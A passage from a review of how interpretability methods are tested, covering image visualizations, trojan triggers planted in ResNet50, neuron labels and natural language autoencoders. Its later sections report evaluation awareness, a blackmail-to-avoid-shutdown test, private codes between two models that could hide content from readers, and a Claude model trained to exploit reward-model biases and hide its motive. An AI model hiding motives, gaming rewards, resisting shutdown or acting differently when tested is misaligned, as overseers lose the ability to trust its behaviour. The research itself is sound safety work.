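added up over channels and layers. For example, if a channel has the activations 5, 1 and 3 and the averaged list is 0, 2 and 3, the method compares 1 with 0, 3 with 2, and 5 with 3, and the loss is $(1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2$. An image tiled with eyes would have far too many large values in any channel that responds to eyes, so the loss discourages the repeated patterns common in other visualizations. Sorting also discards positions. An eye in the wrong place costs nothing in that channel, which helps to explain why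 some of the pictures, including a Persian cat, have an unrealistic structure.

Görgün and colleagues tested whether the network itself assigned the pictures to the right class and whether CLIP, the model that matches images with text, could also recognize the class:

| Method | ResNet50: correct by the network | ResNet50: correct by CLIP | ViT-L-32: correct by the network | ViT-L-32: correct by CLIP |
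|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier search | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 65.8% |

DeepInversion is an older method that also uses statistics of activations. ViT-L-32 is a vision transformer. In two further studies, with 58 and 42 people, VITAL's pictures were also easier to interpret than MACO's. On ViT-L-16, a related transformer, CLIP recognized VITAL's pictures more often than photographs (68.2% against 64.8%). VITAL's pictures may be caricatures in the same sense as the accentuated images, because averaging over 50 photographs removes much of what is specific to each one.

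The older methods may have been at a disadvantage. MACO's accuracy on ResNet50 fell from 29.4% to 2.1% when the resolution rose from 224 to 1,024 pixels, so its results depend heavily on the settings. Pictures from MACO and the Fourier search activated each hidden unit less than the 50 photographs that activated it most. This is odd because both methods are designed to maximize activation, and Geirhos and colleagues observed the opposite in a layer of another ResNet50. VITAL's pictures activated the units about as strongly as those photographs, which is a useful result because the method does not aim directly at high activation.

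Zhou and colleagues classify VITAL as a form of activation maximization, but its standard version does not use the class output when it visualizes a class. It chooses reference images by their labels and then matches their activations in earlier layers, so replacing the last layer's weights with random ones would leave the picture for "cat" unchanged. The picture is therefore better evidence of how the earlier layers represent photographs of cats than of what the "cat" output uses.

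For hidden units, the method avoids this problem by weighting each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. Görgün and colleagues also applied relevance weighting to class outputs. The standard picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed the whole mushroom, while the weighted one showed mainly the cap and the colour of the spores. If the relevance estimates are right, the weighted picture better reflects what the network uses. Görgün and colleagues describe a trade-off between this and how easily people can interpret the picture.

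Another experiment shows how little the network's own answer reveals about such pictures. Görgün and colleagues contaminated the reference sets for ResNet50 with images from outside the class:

| Images from outside the class | Correct by ResNet50 | Correct by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

They present this as evidence that the method is more stable than earlier ones. But it also means the references can add unrelated content to a picture while the network still classifies it correctly almost every time.

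### Testing a similarity that the search has optimized

The layer check was informative about ordinary visualizations because nothing in the search made them resemble photographs inside the network. A method that optimizes for this resemblance will tend to pass the check whether or not its images are good explanations. Görgün and colleagues did not run the layer check, but they recognize the same problem in one of their own measures, which compares late activations for synthesized images and photographs. They describe that measure as aligned with their objective.

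The problem is less severe for accentuation. Its penalty keeps activations in one early layer close to those for a single photograph, while the check compares activations in every layer with those for other photographs of the class. Some settings scored worse than others, so the method doesn't guarantee a good score.

Researchers using VITAL could keep part of the test independent in a similar way. Görgün and colleagues divided ResNet50 into five blocks and found that matching only the first and last was enough for good pictures, so the middle three could be reserved for the test. The test would still be imperfect, because each block computes its activations from the previous block's, but the search would not have optimized the score directly.

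Research on heat maps shows that a test can fail badly once a method optimizes for it. A common test, insertion, starts with a blank image and restores the pixels in the heat map's order of importance. The faster the network's confidence in the class recovers, the better the score. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, built a method that maximizes this score directly. It scored 0.849 on ResNet50, compared with 0.566 for the best established method.

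They then examined whether the high score depended on the features behind the original prediction. For each photograph, they removed channels near the end of the network one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the class probability most, until that probability had fallen below half its original value. They repeated the insertion test without those channels and calculated

$$\rho = \frac{\text{score with the channels removed}}{\text{score with the network intact}}.$$

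The optimized heat maps had the best scores but depended least on what the network had used to classify the photograph. Their $\rho$ was 0.82, so they kept most of their score without the channels that had supported the original answer. For the main established methods, $\rho$ was between 0.38 and 0.46. The optimization could also make ResNet50 report the requested class from an all-black image in 97.1% of cases.

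Zhang and McMillan corrected this by blocking any step of the search that would push a hidden activation further from its value on the original photograph. With the strictest version, $\rho$ fell to 0.42 and the black-image rate to 0.1%, while the insertion score, at 0.590, stayed slightly above those of the established methods. Because this version directly controls the similarity of activations, they removed channels as a separate test of whether it had worked. Even that test can miss a failure. On VGG16, another network, a looser version had an ordinary $\rho$ of 0.42 but still produced the requested class from 95.2% of black images. On a vision transformer, a related test that removed image patches barely distinguished the unconstrained method from two established ones.

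The same approach would suit synthesized images. A researcher could find the channels that a unit depends on when it responds to photographs, remove them, and measure how far the unit's activation falls on the synthesized image. If it hardly falls, the image excites the unit through other channels, even if its activations look similar to those of photographs. This would be a stronger test than correlation because it focuses on the activations that the unit depends on, and because neither accentuation nor VITAL directly optimizes for it.

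It would still not expose the misleading picture of the cow. The unit in that example depends on grass in both photographs and the synthesized image, so removing the channels that respond to grass would stop it from activating in either case. To learn which part of the picture matters, the researcher would have to cover the cow and the grass separately and measure the unit's activation each time.

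## Whether visualizations help people predict behaviour and find flaws

The layer check compares activations and doesn't involve people. In other experiments, researchers show people the visualizations and ask them to predict how a unit will respond to new images, or to find a flaw that someone deliberately hid in a network.

### Choosing the image that excites a unit more

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could predict the activations of single channels in InceptionV1. Participants saw two ImageNet photographs, one from the top of a channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one that activated the channel more. Reference images beside them showed what activated the channel most and least. These were synthetic images made with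 the method from *Feature Visualization* in one condition and real photographs in another.

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was larger, at 72% with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. With only one reference image, these scores fell to 64% and 73%.

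The result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had intended the photographs as a simple baseline. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that looked especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones, although with groups this small the study could have missed moderate differences. Most units therefore have visualizations that are at least somewhat informative. But the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range to make the task easy, so the scores are close to the best people could achieve with these pictures.

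### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

People can pick the right photograph for the wrong reason. In the earlier example of a unit that responds to birds, someone who thinks it responds to branches will still usually choose correctly, because most photographs that activate it contain both. Synthetic images are supposed to prevent this mistake.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which such a mistake should cost points. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different place. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Fifty crowdworkers completed each condition,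 and two of the researchers also took the test:

| Reference images | Crowdworkers | The two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The study's abstract gives 68% instead of 67% for synthetic images. With either figure, synthetic images helped a little compared with no references, but no more than the alternatives did.

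Even the small gain over no references needs to be compared with two simple rules that use no information about the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible would have scored 63%, and so would always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied region. Similarly, in *Pando*, a benchmark with known answers, interpretability methods that do not use gradients failed to outperform methods that treat the model as a black box.

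Synthetic images showed no advantage on a task chosen to suit them, but photographs lost the lead they had in the earlier experiment. This is perhaps because part of that lead came from shared context, such as branches, which helps people match photographs but not decide which part of a photograph matters. The covering task may also have been too hard to reveal differences between the methods. People did well on a few channels and little better than chance on most, and their accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies. A square of fixed size may also cover only part of the important pattern, or much of the image around it.

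### The limits of testing on photographs

Both experiments tested people on photographs or lightly altered photographs, which may favour natural reference images. Borowski and colleagues considered this objection to their own study and replied that explanations are mainly meant to describe how units behave on natural inputs. They also pointed out that supporters of synthesis present its freedom from natural images as a strength, but that it did not help people understand responses to natural images.

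Testing predictions only on photographs is fair if the explanation is supposed to cover ordinary use, but it leaves the unit's other responses unmeasured. For example, a unit might respond to dog fur and, even more strongly, to a kind of static that never occurs in photographs. A participant shown nine photographs of furry dogs as references could get a perfect score, while a picture of the static would not help. The score would be the same if the unit did not respond to static, so it cannot show whether the references have left out something important.

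An experiment to measure that would need test images from outside the natural distribution, including some that excite the unit strongly. People might do better on these with less natural references, or they might do badly with every kind of reference because they cannot tell one patch of static from another. The existing scores do not show which would happen.

### Larger and more accurate networks

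Most of this work used InceptionV1, a small network by later standards. According to the conjecture that Hubinger attributed to Olah, as networks improve, they should at first become easier to interpret because they learn clearer concepts. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They repeated the first kind of experiment, with two photographs and a set of references, on nine networks ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images from the web. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

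People given photographs as references scored about 80% for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but was not clearly related to these scores. Networks whose decisions more closely resembled people's were not easier to interpret either.

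With synthetic references, scores were lower for every network and tended to fall as accuracy rose. Accurate networks could have stranger units, or the visualization method may work less well on designs other than InceptionV1, the network researchers mainly used to develop it. Zimmermann and colleagues reduced this second problem by adjusting the number of steps and the variety of the images for each unit, though they could not revisit every choice. The steadier scores with photographs suggest that at least part of the decline comes from the method.

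People did understand synthetic images significantly better when they came from a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples than from an ordinary one, although photographs were still far more helpful for both models. This agrees with the metamer experiments, in which this training also mattered more than capability.

The results count against the idea that scale alone makes single units clearer, at least up to this size. They are weaker evidence about whether larger networks have clearer concepts overall, because a concept may correspond to a direction that combines many neurons. In the 2026 study of DINOv3, an AI rater found a clear shared concept far more often for sparse autoencoder features than for neurons. The scores also depend on the test being easy. People's performance dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs with less extreme activations, so even a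 score of 80% does not mean that people understand how a unit responds across its range.

They released all the answers as a dataset so that other researchers could develop automatic measures of interpretability and eventually train networks to be more interpretable. A network trained to score well on such a measure could learn to do so without becoming easier to understand, as happened with heat maps optimized for the insertion test.

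### Finding flaws with feature-level adversarial images

A different use for synthesized images is to discover what makes a network go wrong. An ordinary adversarial example is of little help, because it shows that a mistake is possible but usually looks like noise. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, looked for adversarial images that people could describe. They changed the internal activations of the generator BigGAN so that it drew a small patch. Pasted into photographs, the patch had to make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. If $p_\delta$ is the patch that results from a change $\delta$ inside the generator, the search is for

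$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau,\ell}\Big[ L_C\big(A(x, p_\delta, \tau, \ell),\, t\big) \Big] + R(p_\delta).$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch into photograph $x$ at position $\ell$ after a random transformation $\tau$, and $L_C$ is the classifier's error for the target class $t$. Because the search averages over photographs and positions, it favours a patch that works almost anywhere.

The regularizer $R$ penalizes fine detail and can include three more terms, which the paper calls disguises. They reward a patch for looking realistic according to the generator's discriminator, for resembling some definite class according to another classifier, and for not resembling the target. Without the last term, the easiest way to make a network output "fly" might be to draw a fly, which would reveal no flaw.

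In one example, Casper and colleagues made patches to get a classifier to label photographs of bees as "fly". The patch they optimized pixel by pixel had no recognizable objects, but the one they made with the generator contained coloured circles, which suggested that the classifier associated them with flies. To test this, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

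The generated patch could have worked through faint patterns instead of its visible circles. The photograph of a traffic light also has coloured circles but is unlikely to contain the same patterns, so its success supports the explanation that the patch worked through its circles.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of test with a method called SNAFUE. It makes ten adversarial patches with a generator, then searches about 265,000 natural images for those that produce similar activations near the end of the classifier. It tests the 300 closest matches and keeps the ten that work best. SNAFUE found successful natural patches for all nine known attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers. It also found mistakes that nobody had planted. For example, pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope could make the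 classifier label the envelope a carton, and the classifier treated black and white birds much like killer whales.

How often the natural patches worked depended on the classes. When the classifier already tended to confuse the original and target classes, 6.9% of SNAFUE's patches fooled it on at least half the photographs. Patches cut from photographs of the target class and selected in the same way did so 10.4% of the time. Casper and colleagues also tried to make the classifier mistake clothing for vehicles and other traffic-related objects, to see how a car's vision system might miss a pedestrian. The generated patches usually worked on more than half the photographs, but only one of 1,000 natural patches did.

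A generated patch can look natural and fool the classifier reliably, even when natural images with similar late activations mostly fail to fool it. Some of the generated patches may have relied on patterns that people would not notice, or contained the visible feature in an unusually strong form. SNAFUE may also have missed photographs that would have worked better. In any of these cases, an inspector who trusted the generated patch alone would overestimate how often ordinary objects cause the mistake.

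### Planting triggers and asking people to find them

In tests on ordinary networks, nobody knows the full list of flaws. Casper and colleagues therefore planted twelve in a ResNet50. Each flaw was a trojan, an association between a trigger in the image and a wrong answer. There were four triggers of each type:

- Patches, such as a smiley face or a green star, which the researchers pasted into 1 in 3,000 training images
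- Styles, such as jellybeans or wood grain, which they applied to the whole of 1 in 3,000 images
- Natural objects, namely a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. The researchers left these photographs unaltered and changed the labels of about 1 in 1,500, so that photographs containing a fork, for example, received the label "cicada"

Patches then produced the planted answer 92% to 98% of the time, styles 82% to 100%, and natural objects only 31% to 43%.

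The researchers applied nine synthesis methods to the network. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods. Averaging the scores by type of trigger gives:

| Method | Main constraint on the image | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
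| TABOR | Penalties on the size of the pattern | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier search, hidden neurons | Frequencies and transformations | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier search, class output | Frequencies and transformations | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, hidden neurons | A small network draws the image | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, class output | A small network draws the image | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
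| Adversarial patch | Smoothness and transformations | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level patch | A trained generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level patches from a retrained generator | A trained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | Real photographs | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | – | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

A CPPN is a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours clean shapes. Although it has not learned from photographs, it did better on the patches than either trained generator. Methods based on generators or real photographs did best on natural objects, where they scored at least 71%. Their advantage was largest for the kinds of trigger that their prior already made likely.

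Participants did not reliably identify the styles with any method. The best score was 45%, for jellybeans with TABOR. For every patch and every natural object, at least one method let 69% or more of participants succeed. How well a trigger worked on the network did not predict how easy it was to find. Styles were among the most effective triggers and the hardest to identify, while natural objects were the least effective and the easiest to identify with a trained generator.

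This is partly because most of the methods that used a source image inserted a local patch, whereas a style covers the whole image. The researchers adjusted TABOR so that it could change the whole image for these triggers. It had the highest average for styles, but this was still only about twice the chance level.

The low scores of the Fourier searches do not prove that their pictures were unfaithful. A method that maximizes the "orangutan" output is likely to draw an orangutan. That picture correctly shows what excites the output, even though it does not reveal the green star. The Fourier method also works poorly on some later networks, as the comparisons with MACO showed. But the CPPN search maximized the same outputs and found many more triggers, so such a search could reveal the trigger if the image had a suitable form.

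In 12 of the 108 pairings of a single method with a trigger, at most 1% of participants answered correctly, which is far below chance. Random guessing would produce a result that low only about once in 40,000 surveys. For example, 98% of participants identified the fork from the feature-level patches, but only 1% did so from the retrained generator's pictures. Those pictures probably led people to a particular wrong answer, although a shared preference for certain options could have contributed.

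Combining methods did not remove this danger. The combined score was 49%, not significantly above the best single method's 47%. The retrained generator helped 43% of people identify elephant skin, but only 4% succeeded when they also saw the other eight methods' images, perhaps because they could not tell which images to believe.

Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with CLIP, which matched the visualizations to the eight options. CLIP did worse than people, and its average confidence in the right answer was at most 21% for any method. They separately tested 16 heat-map methods on images that already contained the patches. Most were barely better than an edge detector at marking where the patch was.

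### The competition and its secret triggers

A public competition invited researchers to beat the 49% record. Its organizers published the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024). Four teams entered new methods in the main contest. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, they finished in this order:

| Place | Method | How it works | Secret triggers found |
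|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RFLA-Gen2 | Retrains BigGAN to draw adversarial patches | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | FEUD | Synthesizes a patch, describes it with CLIP and redraws it with a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | TextCAVs | Ranks words by how strongly the class output responds to them | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | Prototype Generation | Optimizes pixels with very weak priors | 3 of 4 |

RFLA-Gen2 set a new record. The last column covers a separate challenge, in which teams had to name four more triggers without a list of options. All four were natural objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. A fifth team used SNAFUE and found only the spoon.

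The two methods that found all four, TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2, both compared the altered network with a clean one. TextCAVs converts a word into a direction in the network's activation space, then measures how much a step in that direction changes the class output. Words that matter to the altered network but not to the clean one are likely triggers. RFLA-Gen2 used differences between the two networks' predictions to choose its patches. An inspector who receives a finished network from another company may have no clean version to compare it with.

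Prototype Generation came last with crowdworkers, yet the team that developed it identified three of the four secret objects. Weak priors therefore don't always hide natural triggers, at least from experts. The team had found that maximizing the class output tended to show the class's ordinary features and obscure the trojan, so it changed the objective. Even then, the trojan did not always appear. For the potted plant, the team guessed "Christmas tree".

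The competition entries did not solve the problem of style triggers. Casper and colleagues conclude that existing methods can help people find every patch and natural-object trigger in the benchmark, but that the style triggers are either very hard to interpret with current techniques or too hard for crowdworkers to recognize.

### Triggers that people could not recognize

All the triggers in the benchmark were visible, and the researchers chose objects familiar to the general public because they wanted to evaluate tools for human use. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* told entrants that strongly regularized methods should do well, since people could interpret the triggers. Generators score well on this benchmark when their natural-image prior is right about the trigger, so their high scores are not evidence that the prior is safe in general.

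Someone who wants to hide a flaw can use a trigger that is harder to recognize than a fork. Casper and colleagues point out that the most worrying triggers in security research are those people cannot perceive. A generator that never produces such patterns will not reveal them, however well it scores on forks and apples.

An inspector may be able to detect the benchmark's natural objects without synthesis. If forks are as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs as among the relabelled training images, about 33 of the photographs contain one. With a success rate of 31%, the network would call about ten of them cicadas. An inspector who looked through the photographs the network labelled "cicada" could notice the forks. This method would not work for a special patch or an imperceptible pattern that is absent from the photographs, and synthesis is most needed in those cases.

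Removing the prior does not solve the problem, because the search then finds noise that changes the output of almost any ordinary network. Mirzaei (2025), in *DISTIL*, notes that methods for reconstructing triggers can confuse a planted trigger with such adversarial patterns. *DISTIL* searches with a diffusion model instead, which could again exclude a trigger that the diffusion model cannot generate.

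An inspector can miss an unnatural trigger if the prior is strong, or suspect a clean network if it is weak. To measure both errors, researchers could plant equally effective triggers in two copies of a network, one a familiar object and the other a faint pattern, and leave a third copy clean. Inspectors would have to say which copies contain a trigger before trying to name it. They would then get credit for detecting a pattern that nobody can describe, which is impossible when they must choose from a list of eight recognizable options.

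## Text descriptions of activations

People who inspect language models usually read explanations in text. Requiring these explanations to be in fluent English constrains them much as an image generator constrains a picture. It makes them readable, but the language model that writes them can add details that don't come from the activations, and it may lack words for some of what the network represents.

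The simplest text explanations are short labels for single units. A newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes a whole activation in several sentences and measures how well another model can recover the activation from them.

### Labels for neurons and features

To label a unit, a program collects the passages that activate it most, and a language model writes a phrase describing what they have in common. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, OpenAI researchers automated this labeling for neurons in GPT-2 in 2023, and others later applied the method to sparse autoencoders. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* provides a pipeline for sparse autoencoders, which can have far more features than people could label by hand.

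Labels are usually scored by how well they predict activations. Another language model uses only the label to estimate how active the unit will be on new text, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations. In an easier version, the model only has to identify which passages activate the unit.

A label can do well on such a test by describing something that merely accompanies the real feature. Suppose a unit responds to the word "court", but its label is "crime". Each occurs in 10% of passages, and 9% of passages contain both. If the unit's activation is 1 when "court" is present and 0 otherwise, the label's predictions have a correlation of

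$$\frac{0.09 - 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.89$$

with the real activations. In a collection of sports reports where courts have nothing to do with crime, the correlation would be about zero. Testing on more text of the original kind would not reveal the mistake, but testing on text written to separate the two would. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, include synthesized inputs among their tests of neuron descriptions.

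A label based on activating passages can also miss what the unit does to the output, as with the unit described earlier that promotes the concept of war. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's automated description does not mention "John".

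### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the state of a whole layer at one point in one text, whereas a label describes one unit across many inputs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and presented it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

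The language model under study is the target. An NLA consists of two more models, both made from copies of it:

- The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder. A language model normally converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and here the researchers put the activation, multiplied by a constant, in place of the placeholder's numbers. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
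- The reconstructor reads only this text and estimates the activation. It is a copy of the target cut off at the layer the activation came from, followed by a simple linear step.

Let $h$ be the activation, scaled to length 1, $V$ the verbalizer, $z$ the text it writes and $R$ the reconstructor. Training tries to minimize the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)} \big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big].$$

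The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average.

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, since its output is a list of numbers and the computer can calculate how each weight affects the error. The verbalizer chooses words, and a gradient cannot pass through a choice between one word and another. It therefore learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In the openly released NLAs, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each receives the reward

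$$r(h,z) = -\|h - R(z)\|^2.$$

The update makes descriptions that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Both models train at the same time, so the reconstructor is learning to reconstruct activations from the verbalizer's descriptions while its errors determine which descriptions the verbalizer learns to produce.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models and reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8. As FVE rose, the descriptions also became more useful for answering questions about the text and the model's behaviour, although some gains were small. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on a set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

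### Where the readable English comes from

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, or even its meaning to relate to the activation. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues responded by adding a warm start, a round of ordinary training before the reinforcement learning.

For the warm start, they cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbalizer then learned to produce Claude's text from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude read only the passage, not the activation, and guessed what a model might be "thinking about". It wrote short paragraphs with topic headings, and the verbalizer kept that style throughout training.

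During the reinforcement learning, a penalty also keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-started version $V_0$. The penalty uses the KL divergence, the measure of difference between distributions that Zhou and colleagues used for images. With a strength of $\lambda$, the verbalizer maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V}\big[r(h,z)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(V(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,V_0(\cdot \mid h)\big).$$

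For a fixed reconstructor, the best possible verbalizer is

$$V^*(z \mid h) = \frac{V_0(z \mid h)\, e^{r(h,z)/\lambda}}{Z(h)},$$

where $Z(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same tilted distribution as in Zhou and colleagues' account of image priors. The warm-started verbalizer takes the place of the distribution of natural images, and reconstruction takes the place of the unit's activation.

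Under this formula, the penalty can make a fluent description more likely than an unreadable one that earns more reward. Suppose a garbled string earns 0.1 more reward than a fluent one and $\lambda = 0.01$. The tilt then raises the garbled string's probability relative to the fluent one's by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the warm-started verbalizer was a million times less likely to write the garbled string, that string is still about 45 times less likely after the tilt. The fluency of an NLA's output is therefore no evidence that the activation has a natural description in English.

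The two models could still hide a code in fluent text, for example in the order of the paragraphs. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the paragraphs, paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. These changes lowered FVE only slightly. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) similarly found that, for one released NLA, rewriting a description without changing its meaning moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as replacing the description with that of another activation.

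A verbalizer and reconstructor can nevertheless develop a private code. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose exact content was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Most of this dependence disappeared with a new reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer, but true claims remained useful. The false wording was therefore a convention between the two original models. Dingeto did not find such a code in a released NLA, where the problem was mainly missing detail.

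### Checking descriptions by other means

Because a good reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked several findings with other methods. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". The NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had already planned its rhyme.

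They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They then ran the original text $z$ and the edited text $z'$ through the reconstructor and added a multiple of the difference,

$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z),$$

to the target's activation at the line break. At sufficient strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

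A second intervention is more informative because the edit did not name the desired output. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting vector at one token, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

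An NLA also helped to explain a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

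This pattern led the researchers to suspect that in some training examples, someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong evidence that the descriptions were useful, because the examples existed independently of the NLA. The descriptions only had to get the general theme right to lead the researchers to them.

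### Signs that a model recognizes a test

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in staged situations, for example to see whether it will blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The results are weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use if it behaves well because it has recognized the test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of it that the model did not put into words.

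Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response by Opus 4.6 and flagged the response if at least one description referred to an evaluation. This method flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. It also flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

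Nobody can directly observe what the model represents about being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. In six evaluations, it rose when they steered the activations towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered away from it. In eleven evaluations, rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several differences were within the noise.

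Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't accept that the checks establish what that state is. A state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. This is a fair objection to calling the state a belief. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the model can tell tests from real use, since either representation could let the model behave differently in the two settings.

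The measure can also miss clear cases. In the blackmail test, the model mentioned the test in more responses than the measure flagged. This was partly because the 50 random tokens often missed the short passage where the model mentioned it. Even descriptions of tokens next to that passage did not mention the test. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model recognizes a test.

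### An audit of a deliberately misaligned model

The most demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive. Its developers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal the reason. An AI agent had to investigate and discover that the model was knowingly exploiting such biases.

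With an NLA but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave some agents a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer, also using only generic text. It revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them. By contrast, the NLA helped agents find the root cause, but not significantly more of the model's odd habits.

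The comparison favours NLAs for this purpose, but even the better agents failed in more than four out of five attempts. The researchers had also changed an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from inside the model, although they settled on the final rule before grading all the runs. An NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, and an inspector would not know in advance which layer to use.

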